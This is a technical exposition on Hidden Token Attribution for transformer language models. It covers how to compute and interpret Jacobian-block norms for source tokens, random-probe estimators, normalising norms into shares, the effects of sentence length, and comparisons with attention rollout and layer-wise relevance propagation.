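The norms for single heads don't add up to the norm for the layer. If two heads move the hidden state by 3 and 4 in perpendicular directions, together they move it by 5, not 7. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) reports that in the attention layers of four trained language models, the norm of the heads' combined block was only 22% to 45% of the sum of their separate norms. This is close to what perpendicular contributions would give. Both calculations ranked the source tokens in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.95 and 0.98. Adding up the heads' norms is therefore a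 reasonable shortcut for ranking tokens within one layer, but not for measuring the layer's sensitivity.

Normalisation matters for the target too. A layer's output is already normalised in BERT, but not in most later models. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, give the derivative of the version that skips subtracting the mean. Without the learned scale, it is

$$\frac{1}{S}\left(I - \frac{h h^{\top}}{\lVert h \rVert^2}\right),$$

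where *I* is the identity matrix and *S* is the root mean square of the coordinates of *h*. The factor 1/*S* multiplies every token's block equally, so it cancels in the shares. The matrix in brackets removes any change along *h* itself, because lengthening a vector before normalising it makes no difference to the result. In the three-token network, *h* is (7.5, −1), and a change to token A moves it along the first coordinate, which is almost the direction of *h*. Token A's share therefore drops from 37.7% to 10.6%. With only two coordinates, removing one direction is drastic. With 768, the effect should usually be much smaller, except for a token whose influence lies mostly along the hidden state.

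### The block for one attention head

Software can differentiate a transformer automatically, but working out one head by hand shows what its Jacobian block contains. Let $x_i$ be the vectors entering the head and *r* the querying position, the one whose output we want. Leaving out constant bias terms, the head computes

$$o_r = \sum_i \alpha_{ri} v_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i, \qquad s_{ri} = \frac{x_r^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_i}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

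Here $W_V$ produces the value vectors, $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key maps, *d* is the dimension of the keys, and the attention weights $\alpha_{ri}$ are the softmax of the scores $s_{ri}$.

Suppose we change the vector of another token *m* by a small amount δ. This has two effects on the output:

- The value vector of *m* changes by $W_V\delta$, which moves the output by $\alpha_{rm}W_V\delta$.
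- The key of *m* changes, which raises or lowers the score $s_{rm}$ by $\varepsilon = (W_{QK}^{\top}x_r)^{\top}\delta/\sqrt{d}$. The softmax then changes the weight on *m* by $\alpha_{rm}(1-\alpha_{rm})\varepsilon$ and the weight on every other token *i* by $-\alpha_{ri}\alpha_{rm}\varepsilon$. Multiplying these changes by the value vectors and adding them up gives $\alpha_{rm}(v_m - o_r)\varepsilon$.

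The Jacobian block is the sum of both effects:

$$J_{rm} = \alpha_{rm}\left[W_V + \frac{(v_m - o_r)(W_{QK}^{\top}x_r)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right] \qquad (m \neq r).$$

If the changed token is the querying token itself, its query changes as well, and with it the score of every token. The block then has one more term:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_i \alpha_{ri}(v_i - o_r)(W_{QK}\,x_i)^{\top}.$$

Do and Thai (2026), in *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers*, derive the same three parts and call them value transport, key gating and query gating.

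Without the two gating terms, every block would be the same matrix $W_V$ times an attention weight. The blocks' norms would then be proportional to the attention weights, so each input's share of a head's output would equal its attention weight. Any difference between the shares and the attention weights therefore comes from gating, which is how the attention weights respond when the inputs change.

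Both gating terms depend on how much the value vectors differ. Key gating can move the output only towards or away from $v_m$, and does nothing if $v_m$ already equals the output. Query gating can move the output only along directions in which the attended tokens differ, as Do and Thai prove. If a head attends to five tokens, there are at most four independent directions. Both terms are also zero when a head puts all its weight on one token.

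The gating terms can outweigh the value term. For example, a head might have one-dimensional vectors, with $W_V$, $W_{QK}$ and *d* all equal to 1. If the querying token is 1 and the other token is −1, the output is 0.762.

| | Querying token | Other token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Value transport | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Key gating | 0.210 | −0.210 |
| Query gating | 0.420 | none |
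| Total derivative | 1.511 | −0.091 |
| Share | 94.3% | 5.7% |

Raising the other token by 0.01 raises its value, which alone would raise the output by about 0.0012. But it also makes the token's key match the query better, so the head shifts attention towards a value well below the current output. The output falls by about 0.0009. The token's share is less than half its attention weight because the two effects partly cancel.

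The opposite happens with the querying token. A small change to this token is 12% smaller at the output if the attention weights are held fixed, but 51% larger if the weights can respond. Do and Thai call this reversal a gating-induced regime switch and derive an exact condition for when it can happen in higher dimensions. Because the terms can reinforce or cancel each other, how much each contributes to a token's score can't be determined from their separate norms.

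### The calculation in code

For a hidden state after several layers, the software combines such blocks with those of the residual connections, normalisations and feed-forward blocks. The calculation for one hidden state *h* in BERT-Base is short:

```
x = input embeddings, one row per token
h = hidden state at position j after layer l, computed from x
total[i] = 0 for every token i

for k = 1 to 768:
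    g = gradient of h[k] with respect to x    # one backward pass
    for every token i:
        total[i] += sum of squares of g[i]

norm[i] = square root of total[i]             # Frobenius norm
```

Each backward pass produces row *k* of every token's block at once. The code adds the squares of that row's entries to a running total for each token, so it never stores a whole block. The model should be in evaluation mode, since dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) would otherwise add noise. In a model that attends only to earlier positions, every token after position *j* must get a norm of exactly zero, which is a quick test for mistakes.

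### What the norms measure

The Frobenius norm has a simple interpretation in terms of random noise. Suppose we add independent noise with variance σ² to each coordinate of a token's embedding. By the linear approximation, the mean squared distance that the hidden state moves is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 = \sigma^2 \sum_{k,a} J_{ka}^2 = \sigma^2 \lVert J \rVert_F^2,$$

because the noise in different coordinates is uncorrelated and the cross terms average to zero. The Frobenius norm is therefore the root-mean-square displacement per unit of noise. The spectral norm gives the worst case.

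This explains why tokens A and B swap places in the table. Token A's block stretches one direction by 3 and maps the other to zero, while B's stretches every direction by 2.5. The most effective change to A moves the hidden state further than any change of the same size to B, but a change in a random direction typically moves it less (3/√2 ≈ 2.1 against 2.5). In BERT-Base, the two norms can differ much more. They're equal for a block that responds to only one direction, but the Frobenius norm is about 28 times the spectral norm for a block that stretches all 768 directions equally.

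Jaca and colleagues computed both kinds of measure for the feed-forward blocks of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The spectral norm was above 1 in every layer, so each layer made some small changes grow. They also divided the squared Frobenius norm by the number of dimensions, which gives the average squared stretch of a change in a random direction. This average was below 1 in the first few layers, so a typical change shrank there even though changes in some directions grew.

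The Frobenius norm seems the better default for HTA, which is meant to measure how much a token contributes overall. One extreme direction can dominate the spectral norm even if no two words in the vocabulary differ along it. The Frobenius norm corresponds to noise of equal size in all directions, which is also unlike swapping one word for another, but the score then doesn't depend on a single direction. The spectral norm is the right choice for a claim about limits, such as that no small change to a token could have moved the hidden state by more than a certain amount.

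It's not clear which norm Brunner and colleagues used. They write ‖·‖₂ and call it the L2 norm. For a matrix, that symbol normally means the spectral norm, but some people use "L2 norm" for the Frobenius norm, which treats all the entries as one vector and takes its length. Pascual and colleagues repeat the formula without specifying the norm. Both papers link to Google's BERT code, which doesn't compute attributions. A replication may therefore get somewhat different percentages just because it used the other norm.

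### Summing the coordinates by mistake

A third calculation, the gradient of the sum of a vector's coordinates, is easy to run by accident because gradient functions expect a single number as the target. If one passes a vector to TensorFlow's standard gradient function, it computes this gradient without a warning. PyTorch raises an error if given a vector without further instructions, and a common workaround is to sum the coordinates first, which has the same effect.

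The result has the right shape, one vector per token, but it describes only the effect on the sum $h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_{768}$, so opposite effects on different coordinates cancel. In the three-token network, token C raises the first coordinate and lowers the second by the same amount. If we use the vector's length as the score, token C scores zero even though changing it changes the hidden state.

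In BERT the problem is worse. Each layer ends by subtracting the mean of the coordinates, so at that point they always sum to zero, whatever the input. The layer then multiplies each coordinate $n_k$ by a learned scale $\gamma_k$ and adds a constant $\beta_k$. With $\bar\gamma$ for the average scale, the sum of the final coordinates is

$$\sum_k h_k = \sum_k (\gamma_k - \bar{\gamma})\, n_k + \sum_k \beta_k.$$

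If all the scales were equal, the gradient would be zero for every token and the shares would be undefined. With unequal scales, the shares reflect only each token's effect on one weighted sum of the coordinates, where each coordinate is weighted by how far its scale is from the average. This effect has little to do with how much the token contributes to the hidden state.

Brunner and colleagues' formula doesn't rule out this calculation either. They use the gradient symbol for the derivative of a vector, and "L2 norm" would be unambiguous if that derivative were itself a vector. This isn't evidence that they made the mistake, but anyone comparing new results with theirs should know it's possible.

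### Dependence on the hidden coordinates

The correct norms have a different weakness because they depend on the units of the hidden coordinates. Suppose we triple the second coordinate of the three-token network and divide its weight in the logit by three. The model's logit stays the same for every input, but the second row of every block is now three times as large, and C overtakes A, with 22.5% against 21.3%. Rotating the coordinates wouldn't have this effect, because a rotation changes neither norm.

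For a single attention head, we can multiply $W_V$ by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the linear map that combines the heads. Every later hidden state and prediction stays the same, but the shares for the head's output can change. Measuring after the combining map avoids this problem. For the output of a whole BERT layer, normalisation ties the coordinates together, so not every rescaling leaves the model unchanged. But a change of 0.1 in one coordinate still may not affect the later layers as much as the same change in another.

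Do and Thai make the choice of units explicit. They measure the length of a change *u* in the hidden state by $\sqrt{u^{\top}Mu}$, where *M* is a matrix that the researcher picks. The identity matrix gives ordinary length. In the same way, the Frobenius norm becomes

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(J^{\top} M J)},$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

One option is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation over a large set of texts. Tripling a coordinate also triples its standard deviation, so the shares no longer change. Using the inverse of the coordinates' covariance matrix instead keeps the shares the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates. Both options make the result depend on the chosen texts and give a lot of weight to coordinates that hardly vary.

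For the final hidden state, one can instead choose $M = W^{\top}W$, where *W* is the unembedding matrix. This measures a change by how far it moves the logits, so rescaling the hidden coordinates and adjusting *W* to compensate doesn't change the scores. It also brings the method closer to explaining the model's output. In the three-token network, which has a single logit, the norms become the lengths of the logit's gradients. No choice of *M* is neutral, so a paper that reports shares should state which coordinates it used and ideally show whether the ranking stays the same under a reasonable alternative, such as dividing by standard deviations.

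### What the exact calculation costs

The exact calculation takes 768 backward passes for one hidden state in BERT-Base. A sentence of 58 tokens, the average length that Brunner and colleagues report for their main dataset, has 58 × 12 = 696 hidden states across the layers, so it takes 534,528 backward passes. The full dataset has 21,723 tokens and takes about 200 million.

Computing the derivatives forward instead of backward takes fewer passes when one wants every hidden state. A forward-mode pass, also called a Jacobian–vector product, starts from a small change to one input and calculates its effect on everything above it. One pass for one coordinate of one token gives a column of that token's block for every position and every layer. All the blocks for the sentence then take 58 × 768 = 44,544 passes, a twelfth as many as with backward passes. For a single hidden state, backward passes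 are still much better because each one covers all the source tokens.

| Method (58 tokens, 12 layers) | Passes for one hidden state | Passes for all 696 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, backward | 768 | 534,528 |
| Exact, forward | 44,544 | 44,544 |
| 20 random probes, backward | 20 | 13,920 |
| 20 random probes, forward | 1,160 | 1,160 |

Software can run many passes in parallel, which saves time but needs more memory. Storing the blocks themselves is rarely practical. Stored as 32-bit numbers, all the blocks for this one sentence would take up about 95 gigabytes.

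The spectral norm is harder to compute efficiently. Jaca and colleagues estimate it for a whole attention layer by power iteration. They start from a random change to the input, push it forward through the layer, pull the result back with a vector–Jacobian product, rescale it to length one, and repeat this 50 times. The change turns towards the direction that the layer stretches most. This suits a single huge matrix, but HTA needs a separate norm for each token, and each token's block has its own most-stretched direction. Running 50 rounds of two passes for each of 58 tokens takes 5,800 passes, compared with 768 to build the blocks exactly and compute their spectral norms directly.

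### Random probes

The Frobenius norm has a cheaper estimate, known as Hutchinson's estimator. Instead of differentiating each coordinate of *h* in turn, we give every coordinate a random sign and differentiate the signed sum. Let *z* be a vector of 768 independent signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. One backward pass gives $z^{\top}J_i$ for every token *i*. With $M_i = J_i J_i^{\top}$, the squared length of this vector is

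$$\lVert z^{\top}J_i \rVert^2 = \sum_{k,l} z_k z_l\,(M_i)_{kl}.$$

When *k* and *l* are the same, $z_k z_l$ is always 1. When they differ, it's equally likely to be 1 or −1, so those terms average to zero. What remains is the sum of the diagonal entries of $M_i$, which equals the sum of the squared entries of $J_i$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z^{\top}J_i \rVert^2 = \lVert J_i \rVert_F^2.$$

With *K* random vectors, or probes, we average the *K* squared lengths and take the square root. In the code above, we replace `h[k]` with the dot product of *z* and *h*, run the loop *K* times, and divide the totals by *K*. The forward version works the same way, with random signs on the coordinates of one token's embedding.

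Summing the coordinates is the special case in which every sign is positive. In the three-token network, this probe gives token C a length of 0, while a probe with opposite signs gives it 2. The average of the squares is (0 + 4)/2 = 2, and its square root is the correct norm, 1.41. Averaging the lengths without squaring would give 1, so the lengths must be squared first. Either probe gives the correct norms for tokens A and B.

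As C shows, the error depends on the block. For one probe, the variance of the squared length is

$$2\sum_{k \neq l} (M_i)_{kl}^2 \;\le\; 2\sum_q \sigma_q^4,$$

where the $\sigma_q$ are the block's singular values, the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions. Averaging over *K* probes divides the variance by *K*, and taking the square root halves the relative error. The relative standard error of the norm is therefore at most about

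$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2Kr}}, \qquad r = \frac{\left(\sum_q \sigma_q^2\right)^2}{\sum_q \sigma_q^4}.$$

The number *r* is roughly how many directions the block stretches substantially. It's 1 if a single direction dominates and 768 if the block stretches all directions equally. With 20 probes, the error is up to about 16% when *r* is 1 and about 2% when *r* is 50. Getting below 5% in the worst case takes about 200 probes, which is still less computation than the exact calculation.

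Maiorca and colleagues use this estimator on larger models, with the logits as the target. A vocabulary has far more entries than a hidden state, so one backward pass per logit would take too much compute. In one experiment they use 8 probes for each of 128 output positions per document. By the formula above, the estimate of a single block's norm could be off by about 25%, but they add up the norms over the sampled positions and compare only rankings, so much of the error should average out. To compare 16 models, they use a substitute that takes less compute, the gradient of the log-probability of the actual next token. Like the Scopes, this gradient covers only one direction, so more probes wouldn't make it an estimate of the full norm.

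In practice, *r* is unknown, but one can estimate the error from the probes themselves. If *s* is the standard deviation of a token's squared lengths across the probes, the standard error of its estimated norm is about *s*/(2√*K*) divided by the norm.

For the shares, it's better to resample the probes. One can draw *K* of the existing probes at random with replacement, recompute all the shares, repeat this several hundred times, and look at the spread. This takes no new passes. It also accounts for correlated errors in the backward version, where every token uses the same probes and one therefore can't simply combine the separate standard errors. If two tokens often swap ranks across resamples, the data don't support ranking one above the other.

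Running the exact calculation on a few hidden states is also worthwhile, because it takes only 768 passes for each and catches programming errors that resampling can't. If a program always used positive signs, for example, every probe would give the same wrong answer, and resampling would show no error.

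## Turning the norms into relative contributions

The norms of the Jacobian blocks have no fixed scale, so HTA divides each one by their sum (7.95 in the three-token network).

### What the division gains and loses

The resulting shares lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 at every layer and in every model, even if one model's hidden states have much larger coordinates than another's. Attention weights have the same two properties, which is why Pascual and colleagues treat shares and attention weights as directly comparable. They correlate each set of attention weights with the matching set of shares. The raw norms would give the same correlations, because multiplying all the values in a set by one positive constant doesn't change a correlation. The division matters when one averages over many hidden states, since those with large norms would otherwise dominate the average.

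Converting norms to shares discards their absolute size. Norms of 3 and 1 give shares of 75% and 25%, and so do norms of 0.3 and 0.1, although the second hidden state is a tenth as sensitive to both tokens. A token's share can also change while the hidden state's sensitivity to it stays the same. If a token's norm stays at 3 from one layer to the next while the other tokens' norms grow from a total of 6 to 12, its share falls from 33% to 20%.

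Taking a norm discards the sign before the division, as *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) notes for pixel scores in image classifiers. Adding the norms also ignores the blocks' directions relative to each other. For example, if *h* = *x*_A − *x*_B, each token gets 50%, even though changing both embeddings by the same amount does not change *h*.

Changes of this kind occur in BERT, which adds the same segment vector to every token of a sentence. The derivative of a hidden state with respect to that vector is the sum of the blocks for all those tokens, so opposite blocks cancel. Adding the tokens' shares therefore can't show how much the segment vector matters. In the three-token network the blocks mostly reinforce each other, and the Frobenius norm of their sum is 7.04, not far below the sum of their norms, 7.95.

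### Squaring before dividing

Some sensitivity methods square the derivatives and add them up without taking a square root. Dividing squared norms by their total gives the three tokens quite different shares:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 3.00 | 3.54 | 1.41 |
| Share of the summed norms | 37.7% | 44.5% | 17.8% |
| Squared norm | 9 | 12.5 | 2 |
| Share of the summed squares | 38.3% | 53.2% | 8.5% |

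Squaring the norms doesn't change the ranking of the tokens, but it widens the gaps between their shares, sometimes by a lot in a long sentence. Suppose a hidden state's own token has an ordinary share of 10.7% among 58 tokens, and the other 57 have equal norms. Its norm is then 6.8 times that of any other token, and its squared share is 45%. From the same derivatives, a researcher using ordinary shares could attribute almost 90% of the hidden state to context, while one using squared shares could attribute only 55%.

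Squared shares have a clearer meaning in one respect. If every embedding gets equal random noise, a token's squared share is the fraction of the hidden state's mean squared displacement that comes from that token. The sum of the unsquared norms is only an upper limit on the displacement, reached only if every token's effect lines up perfectly. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) uses squared derivatives to score words for a text classifier. It notes that these scores add up to the squared length of the gradient, which isn't directly related to the amount of evidence for a category.

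Squared shares are also better for adding up the tokens of a word. With ordinary shares, a word's total can rise simply because the tokenizer has split it. Suppose a word consists of four tokens with a norm of 1 each, and the only other token has a norm of 2. The word's ordinary shares add up to 4/6, or 67%. But if we treat its four embeddings as one long vector, the joint block has a Frobenius norm of √4 = 2, and its ordinary share is 50%. Squared shares give 50% either way.

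HTA uses unsquared norms, so a comparison with the results of Brunner and colleagues requires them too. The random probes described earlier estimate squared norms first, so it is easy to report both the squared and unsquared versions.

### Longer sentences, smaller shares

Because the shares add up to 1, the average share in a sentence of *n* tokens is 1/*n*. For 58 tokens, that is 1.7%. After BERT's last layer, the median share that a token contributes to the hidden state at its own position is 10.7%, about six times that average. In an 11-token sentence, the same share would be only 1.2 times the average.

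Brunner and colleagues found that tokens had slightly larger shares in their own hidden states on CoLA, a set of sentences for judging grammaticality, than on their main dataset. They attribute this to CoLA's shorter sentences, which average 11 tokens, compared with 58 per example in the main dataset. On CoLA, some other token was the largest contributor slightly more often, and they also attribute this to sentence length. That explanation is less convincing, because dividing by the total never changes which token contributes most, and a shorter sentence has fewer other tokens that could be the largest contributor.

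One remedy is to multiply each share by *n*, which gives its ratio to an even split. Each hidden state's shares should be multiplied before any averaging. Suppose one token has a share of 20% in a 26-token sentence and another has 5% in a 92-token sentence (the shortest and longest lengths in the main dataset). Their ratios are 5.2 and 4.6, which average 4.9. Multiplying the average share by the average length instead gives 7.4, which is higher than either ratio.

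The ratio removes only part of the dependence on length. The next table gives an example in which a token's own norm is 5 and every other token's is 1, for the average lengths of CoLA, a third dataset called MNLI, and the main dataset.

| Tokens | Even split | Own share | Ratio to even | Own norm divided by average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9.1% | 33.3% | 3.7 | 5 |
| 39 | 2.6% | 11.6% | 4.5 | 5 |
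| 58 | 1.7% | 8.1% | 4.7 | 5 |

The last column is constant here because each added token contributes as much as the others. If the added tokens contribute nothing, the correction introduces an effect of length instead of removing one. Suppose a hidden state depends equally on ten nearby tokens and on no others. Each of the ten has a share of 10% whether the sentence has 20 tokens or 100, but its ratio to even rises from 2 to 10. Real sentences presumably fall between these two cases, so no formula can remove the effect of length entirely.

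Comparing only sentences of equal length avoids the problem. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) did this for translation models in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*. In each of their evaluation sets, all 1,000 sentence pairs had the same source length and the same target length, such as 20 tokens in English and 23 in French. They saw the same patterns in sentences of 16, 25 and 29 tokens, a useful check that a result isn't peculiar to one length. The drawback is having to discard most of the data.

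A token's share can fall because its own norm shrank or because the other tokens' norms grew. Readers can tell which if they have one extra number for each hidden state, the sum of the norms, because multiplying the shares by that sum recovers every norm. But raw norms depend on the scale of the hidden coordinates, so they compare poorly between models and sometimes between layers. It makes sense to report the shares, the ratios to an even share and the sums together.

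### Position in models that see only earlier tokens

In a model whose tokens attend only to themselves and earlier positions, each hidden state depends only on the input tokens up to its position. The first hidden state depends on one token, so that token's share is 100% at every layer and for every text. An even split gives each token 50% at the second position and 5% at the 20th. A share of 30% is therefore less than an even share at the second position but six times an even share at the 20th.

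An average over positions hides this. If all visible tokens contributed equally to each hidden state, a token's average share of its own hidden state would be 29% in a 10-token text and 5% in a 100-token text. One should leave out the first position, where the share is always 100%, and either compare hidden states at the same position or use the ratio to even, with *n* as the number of visible tokens.

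### Which total to divide by

HTA divides each norm by the sum of the norms over the source tokens for one hidden state. Dividing by a different total measures something different, but papers sometimes describe the results in nearly the same words.

| Total taken over | What adds up to 1 | Comparison it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Source tokens, for one hidden state | The shares of that hidden state | Which tokens the hidden state is most sensitive to |
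| All source–target pairs in a text | The scores of all the source tokens | Which tokens have the most influence on the whole text |
| Layers, for one group of neighbours | That group's values across the layers | In which layer the group's contribution peaks |

Maiorca and colleagues use the second kind of total for language models, with the logits at each position as the targets. They add up the norms of a token's blocks over all the positions it can affect, then divide by the sum over all pairs. Targets with large norms therefore count for more. Suppose two sources have norms of 9 and 1 for one target, and 0.1 and 0.9 for another. The first source scores 9.1/11, or 83%. If we calculate the shares for each target, then average them, both sources score 50%.

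Earlier tokens have an advantage too, because they can affect more positions. If all blocks in a three-token text had equal norms, the tokens would score 50%, 33% and 17%. To correct for this when comparing scores, Maiorca and colleagues convert them to ranks and subtract the average rank in each of 50 bins of relative position. When they compare 16 models, they instead normalise at each output position first, then average a token's shares over the sampled positions that can depend on it. This gives every output position equal weight, but the scores no longer add up to 1.

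Brunner and colleagues use the third kind of total in a figure about context. They group a token's neighbours by distance: first, second, third, fourth and fifth, sixth to tenth, and everything further away. They average each group's shares over the dataset, then divide by the group's total over the 12 layers. This shows in which layer each group contributes most.

Dividing each group's average share by its total across layers doesn't show which group contributes most in a given layer. Suppose there are two layers, and the nearest neighbours have average shares of 20% and then 10%, while distant tokens have 0.5% and then 1%. After the division, the nearest neighbours have 67% and 33%, and the distant tokens have 33% and 67%. A reader could take this to mean that distant tokens matter more in the second layer, although a near neighbour there has ten times the share of a distant token. Brunner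 and colleagues plot the contributions by distance separately, and that plot is the one to use for comparing near and distant tokens.

Pascual and colleagues face a related problem when they plot contributions by relative position. A 64-token sentence has 63 pairs of adjacent tokens but only one pair that is 63 positions apart. They therefore divide the total contribution at each distance by the number of times that distance occurs, so that long distances don't score low just because they are rare. The result still depends partly on sentence length, because a distance of 60 occurs only in sentences of at least 61 tokens, where an even split gives each token at most 1.6%. A distance of 1 also occurs in six-token sentences, where an even split gives each token 17%. Dividing each share by the even share before averaging would reduce this bias.

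### Why shares can't be multiplied layer by layer

It would take far less computation to calculate shares for each layer separately and multiply them than to differentiate through the whole network. But the result can be completely wrong, as an example with single numbers shows. The first layer computes

$$m_1 = A + B, \qquad m_2 = A,$$

and the second computes $e = m_1 - m_2$. In the first layer, $m_1$ gets 50% from each input and $m_2$ gets 100% from A. In the second, *e* gets 50% from each of $m_1$ and $m_2$. Multiplying along each route and adding the routes gives

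$$A: \; 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1 = 75\%, \qquad B: \; 0.5 \times 0.5 = 25\%.$$

But *e* = (*A* + *B*) − *A* = *B*, so the true shares are 0% for A and 100% for B. The chain rule keeps the signs, so it gives the correct derivative with respect to A, 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0. Taking absolute values in each layer turns the −1 into 1, so the two routes from A add up instead of cancelling.

Dividing by the total causes a separate error, even without cancellation. Let $m_1 = 10A$, $m_2 = B$ and $e = m_1 + m_2$. Each middle value depends on only one input, so multiplying the shares gives A and B 50% each, although their true shares are 91% and 9%. Multiplying undivided norms would give the correct shares here, but it would still give A 67% in the first example.

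How much routes cancel in a trained transformer has to be measured. Maiorca and colleagues found little cancellation between heads within single attention layers, but the example is about routes that pass through different layers, and their finding doesn't settle how much those cancel.

Attention rollout multiplies layer scores in this way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it as treating each layer's attention matrix as a set of transition probabilities, which can't be negative. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) states the underlying assumption that every intermediate vector is a weighted sum of the input embeddings, with one scalar weight per token. *GlobEnc* (2022) starts from better layer scores, which are based on norms and include the residual connections and normalisations, but it also combines them by rollout, so it can't represent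 cancellation between layers either.

Newer methods such as *DecompX* (2023) and *DePass* (2025) keep a separate vector for each input token, pass these vectors through the layers, and turn them into scores only at the end. In the first example, A's part of *e* would correctly be *A* − *A* = 0.

### Scores that add up by construction

HTA's shares add up to 1 because the last step of the calculation forces them to. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method that Voita and colleagues adapted to translation models, instead starts from a total and divides it up. The total is the logit of the model's top choice for the next word. Working backwards, LRP splits the relevance of each neuron among the neurons that feed into it, in fractions that sum to 1. The total therefore stays the same all the way down:

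$$f = \sum_i R_i^{(L)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)},$$

where *f* is the logit and $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron *i* in layer *l*. A token's score is the sum of the relevances of its input coordinates. (In a translation model some relevance passes from the decoder, which writes the translation, to the encoder, which reads the source. The total over all source tokens and all earlier words of the translation still equals the logit.)

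Voita and colleagues count only positive contributions when computing the fractions, so if three inputs push a neuron by +3, +1 and −2, their relative contributions are 75%, 25% and 0%. For softmaxes, normalisations and residual connections, they first approximate each input's contribution as the gradient times the input, plus an equal share of the function's value at zero. They also tried giving positive and negative contributions equal weight, but rejected this because the heatmaps didn't look reasonable. That is a weak test, since a heatmap can look odd to a person and still accurately show what the model does.

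LRP divides up the value of an output, whereas HTA's norms add up to a total that the network doesn't compute. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) draws the same distinction between explaining a function's value and explaining its variation, which derivatives measure. Another difference is that this form of LRP explains an output, so its scores describe one predicted word rather than a hidden state.

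Scores that add up to an output don't always make sensible proportions. In the three-token network, gradient times input gives 0 for A, +1 for B and −2 for C, which add up to the logit of −1. Dividing by that total gives 0%, −100% and 200%. Voita and colleagues avoid such results by discarding negative contributions. They also set the logit to 1, so their proportions lose absolute size and sign, as HTA's do.

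A fixed total also doesn't guarantee a correct division. In the cancellation example, if *A* and *B* both equal 1, then $m_1$ is 2, $m_2$ is 1 and *e* is 1. Under the positive-only rule, $m_1$ receives all of the relevance because $m_2$ lowers *e*. That relevance is then split equally between *A* and *B*, although *A* has no effect on *e*. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) acknowledges that a good decomposition must do more than add up to the output. For example, it must also have a suitable ratio between positive and negative scores.

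Fixing the total also makes contributions depend on position, as described above. The first word of a translation has no earlier words to depend on, so the source scores 100% by definition, and Voita and colleagues start their plots at the second word. They found that the source's contribution then declines as the translation gets longer. They suggest that a longer prefix leaves the model less uncertain about which source words to use and requires it to focus more on fluency. But the source's share would decline even if all tokens contributed equally. With 20 source tokens, it would fall from 100% at the first step to 48% at the 23rd because the prefix grows.

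Voita and colleagues' comparisons at the same step don't have this problem. In one experiment, they replaced the correct beginning of each translation with the beginning of an unrelated sentence. The source's contribution dropped sharply at every position, even when the unrelated beginning was a single token. The prefix had the same number of tokens in both conditions, so its length can't explain the drop.

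## Testing the linear approximation

All the shares discussed so far come from derivatives at a single point, the actual input. But the accuracy of a statement such as "this hidden state is 11% its own word" depends on how well a linear approximation describes the network some distance from that point.

### What the Taylor argument supports

If the embedding of each token *i* changes by $\delta_i$, the Taylor expansion that Brunner and colleagues use to justify HTA is

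$$h(x + \delta) = h(x) + \sum_i J_i\,\delta_i + \text{error}.$$

In a smooth network, halving all the changes halves the linear term and cuts the error to about a quarter, so the linear term dominates once the changes are small enough. A small change to a token with a large Jacobian block therefore typically moves the hidden state further than an equally small change to a token with a small block. We can't conclude more than this from the argument, or use it to determine how small the changes must be.

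Reading a share as the amount of a word in a hidden state requires three further assumptions, each of which can fail. It assumes that sensitivity to a token tracks how much the token supplies, that the linear approximation holds over the distance between two real words, and that saturated softmaxes and normalisation layers do not distort the derivatives much.

### Sensitivity is not amount

In a linear network, the Jacobian is the same for every input. If token A in the three-token network had the embedding (0, 1) instead of (1, 1), it would add nothing to the hidden state, but its share would still be 37.7%.

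We can measure how much each token contributes by multiplying its block by its embedding and taking the length of the result. For tokens A, B and C, the lengths are 3.00, 2.69 and 2.83, so the shares are 35.2%, 31.6% and 33.2%. Token C has by far the smallest share under HTA, but it contributes about as much as the others here because its embedding has a large component in the only direction its block responds to.

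How far the two measures differ in a trained model depends on its embeddings. Maiorca and colleagues argue that the measures should rank tokens similarly if the input vectors have about the same length and no preferred direction, and if the heads' contributions don't systematically cancel. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, they multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector that the head writes from that token, which gives a score close to an amount. They summed these scores over all heads and output positions and compared the sums with the norms of the Jacobian blocks for the model's logits. The average rank correlation over 85 documents was 0.635. It fell to 0.534 when they used the attention weights alone.

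The two rankings are related but far from interchangeable. The gap also arises partly because the attention score adds up separate layers, while the Jacobian measures influence through the whole network. The result is for logits, so the correlation could be higher or lower for a hidden state in a middle layer.

### Large steps and saturated attention

A vocabulary is a finite set of vectors, so replacing "old" with "young" changes the embedding in a single step, usually in every coordinate. A linear approximation that is excellent for a change a hundredth of that size can be useless for the replacement.

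Attention gives a simple example. Suppose a head chooses between two keys, and the score of the first is 6 higher than that of the second. The softmax gives the first key a weight of

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-6}} = 0.9975.$$

The derivative of *w* with respect to the gap is *w*(1 − *w*) = 0.0025. If a different word closes the gap completely, the linear approximation predicts that *w* falls by 6 × 0.0025 = 0.015, but it falls to 0.5, a drop 34 times as large. This problem, called saturation, occurs because the softmax is nearly flat at a gap of 6, where the derivative is taken, and steep near zero.

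The linear approximation can also overestimate the change. If the gap widens from 6 to 12, the predicted rise is again 0.015, but *w* can rise by only 0.0025 before it reaches 1.

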